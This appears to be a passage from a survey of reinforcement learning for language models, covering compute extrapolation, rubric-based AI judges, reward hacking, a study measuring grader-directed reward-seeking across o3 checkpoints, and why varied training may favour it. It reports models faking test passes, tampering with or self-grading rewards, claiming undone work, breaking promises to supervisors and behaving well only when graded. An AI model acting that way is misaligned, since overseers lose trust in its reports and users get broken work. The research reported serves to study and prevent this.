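But reinforcement learning can also weaken skills. PPO lowered InstructGPT's reading comprehension scores far more than SFT had, and Olmo 3 lost factual knowledge during its reinforcement learning stage. The KL explanation does not easily account for InstructGPT's losses, because even a much stronger KL penalty failed to restore the scores. Shenfeld and colleagues used small language models and rewarded only correct answers, so their result may not hold for long runs or for rewards based on preferences.

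### Thinking beyond the training budget

Some models can also benefit from reasoning past the limit set during reinforcement learning, which might be 100,000 tokens. Tillman (2026) calls this "compute extrapolation" in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 probably stopped improving at about their training limit. According to Tillman, some newer models keep improving well past theirs, perhaps only in certain fields, and labs began to master this within the past year.

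The training budget, N, needs a careful definition, because one unusually long task would otherwise raise it. Tillman sets N so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used N or less. The ceiling is then the multiple of N at which extra thinking stops helping, and the slope p describes how well the earlier trend continues:

score = f(N) + p · (f(C) − f(N))

Here C is the compute used on a task and f is the trend fitted to results below N. If a model scores 60% at N and the trend predicts 70% at ten times N, an actual score of 65% gives a slope of 0.5.

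Outsiders can rarely measure this because companies don't publish how much compute each training task used. If Tillman is right, testing a model with an ordinary amount of compute can seriously underestimate what it can do with a large amount. Gains would also reach beyond training in a second way, since the model would be solving problems that need more work than any it practiced on.

Tillman expects high ceilings mainly in fields where a model can easily recognize partial progress, such as math and computer security. In writing or strategy, it is harder to tell whether another hour of work has improved the result, which also makes these tasks hard to reward.

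### Rubrics and AI judges

Developers can train models directly on open-ended tasks if they can score the results. A common approach is to replace the answer key with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. One round of training works like this.

1. An expert or a language model writes the rubric and assigns points to each criterion.
2. The policy writes several answers to the prompt.
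3. An AI judge decides which criteria each answer meets and adds up the points.
4. GRPO compares each total with the group's average and updates the policy.

For a question about a persistent headache, the rubric might give 5 points for listing the symptoms that need urgent care, 3 for asking about current medicines, and 2 for not making a firm diagnosis. An answer that does the first two but makes a firm diagnosis would earn 8 of the 10 points.

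A judge can answer these narrow questions more consistently than a broad one such as "How good is this answer?", and the developer can see why an answer scored well. But the judge is still a learned model, and the rubric leaves things out. An answer could meet all three criteria and still recommend a dangerous dose of painkillers. The judge might also give credit for a vague mention of urgent care. As training continues, the policy finds more answers of this kind, so over-optimization becomes a risk again. ByteDance found that giving the judge a known solution to compare against helps, but most advice and creative writing tasks don't have one.

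In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to behavior that has no answer key. They built a dataset of realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education, and trained models to show traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

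Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce this with open-weight models. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps of GRPO, using 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step, or 51,200 answers in all. The model improved in areas it had not trained on, did better on general alignment tests, and became harder to push into a bad persona. Two newer models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their computer-generated training data was not good enough for these models, which also had less room to improve.

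Scores on such benchmarks can be misleading if similar AI judges provide the training reward and grade the tests, because a model that learned to satisfy a bias the judges share would appear to behave better.

Companies are also extending reinforcement learning to research. BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on research tasks written by physicists. A research task may combine a calculation that a program can check with choices that need judgment, such as which approximation to use.

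### How models exploit tests and graders

Verifiable rewards can be gamed, although Karpathy called them "non-gameable". A check measures only whether an answer passes, so training can reinforce passing answers even when the model hasn't done the task. For example, a program can return the expected outputs without computing them, or it can skip or change the tests. If an AI judge gives the reward, the model can claim work it never did. Microsoft had to close several such loopholes while training MAI-Thinking-1.

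*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studied this in four deliberately flawed environments. In the first, the model could raise a substitute measure without doing the real task. In the second, it could tamper with the reward, and in the third, it could grade itself. The fourth had rules that depended on context. Models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that learned exploits can behave like general skills. They transfer to new tasks, help a model find further exploits sooner, and can spread to other models that learn from its outputs. A developer who distills several specialist models into one could therefore pass on their exploits along with their abilities.

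Researchers disagree about how often reward hacking leads to worse behavior. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarizes a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who trained models on Anthropic's production coding environments. Models that learned to exploit the rewards also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users in other tests. Three measures helped: preventing the exploits, adding varied safety training with RLHF, and telling the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable in that setting ("inoculation prompting").

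*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the experiment with open models and tools. The models consistently learned to exploit the rewards, but serious misbehavior appeared in only some of the tests. Exploiting a faulty check is therefore a better-established risk than serious misbehavior.

"Non-gameable" describes math with a reliable answer key fairly well, since the model has no test files to change. It is much less accurate for agents, which can act on the computer that runs the checks.

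### Reward-seeking in an o3 training run

A model may learn to do tasks well, or to work out what its grader rewards and provide that. These look the same as long as the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished between them by changing what a model believed about its grader.

They used harmless preferences about coding style, such as whether to write a Python operation as a list comprehension or a for-loop.

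1. They wrote documents resembling news articles, textbooks and papers, which described graders that reward comprehensions and a developer that prefers for-loops.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They asked both copies to write code, with no instruction about style.

The grader gap is how often the first copy uses comprehensions minus how often the second does. If the first uses them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. A single copy would be weaker evidence, because the documents might make comprehensions more common just by mentioning them often.

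The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to several checkpoints from one capabilities-focused o3 training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, whether the opposing preference belonged to users or to the developer. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the developer, the gap stayed near zero. This makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents.

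Tests of honesty showed the same pattern. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The documents had described a grader that rewards either honesty or finishing the task. Which grader they described strongly affected whether the late checkpoint kept its promise, but made little difference for the early checkpoint. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

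The team checked the measure on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of GPT-OSS-120B to exploit rewards. That version's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned exploitation less thoroughly.

Reward-seeking is different from exploiting a test. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without any reasoning about the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as good behavior appears to earn the reward. A reward-seeking model can also fail to follow a plain request. One late checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers.

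The study followed only one training run and didn't measure the version of o3 that OpenAI released. There are related signs in other models, though. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, which is weaker evidence than the model changing its behavior to suit the grader.

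### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It breaks the change in a trait's frequency into separate, measurable training pressures. It aims to identify the pressures that make harmful traits more common, so that developers can address the cause. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. A separate work, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

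Training on more kinds of task gives a strategy that works on all of them a growing advantage over specialized tricks. Suppose a run has a million rollouts, spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward in at most 100,000 rollouts. With 10,000 kinds of task, that falls to 100. The general strategy can earn a reward in all million rollouts in both cases.

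In the toy model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even when it is very rare at the start. The variety needed follows roughly a power law in how rare the reasoning was at the start.

This matters because developers are making training more varied. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning for agents now covers about a million environments. But careful problem-solving also works across environments, so the same pressure could help explain why useful skills transfer. Reward-seeking has the advantage where graders make mistakes, because a model that tracks the grader can earn rewards that honest work does not, so more accurate grading would reduce that advantage.

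### Effects on manner and ability

Both methods can go wrong when the reward differs from what the developer wants. Preference fine-tuning can make a model flattering or convincingly wrong, because people sometimes prefer such answers. Outcome-reward reinforcement learning can train a model to exploit gaps in the checking program, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. A developer can often expose bad code with new tests, but convincing errors are harder to catch because finding them takes a judge with more time or knowledge than the original raters.

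Together, the two side effects indicate that preference training can change a model's abilities and that training on checked results can change its conduct. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, models learned during preference training to make false arguments consistent enough to fool a careful reader, which takes some skill. In the o3 run, training aimed at capabilities changed the circumstances in which the model kept its promises. The work on beneficial traits goes further by using reinforcement learning to change conduct on purpose.

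The two kinds of training can also affect each other. In the Anthropic study, RLHF helped prevent the wider misbehavior that came from exploiting coding rewards. RLHF may not be enough for a model that seeks reward, since such a model could behave well in safety training and on alignment tests only because it expects a good grade. A good test score would then be weak evidence of how it acts when nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend looking for reward-seeking in checkpoints during training as well as in the finished model.
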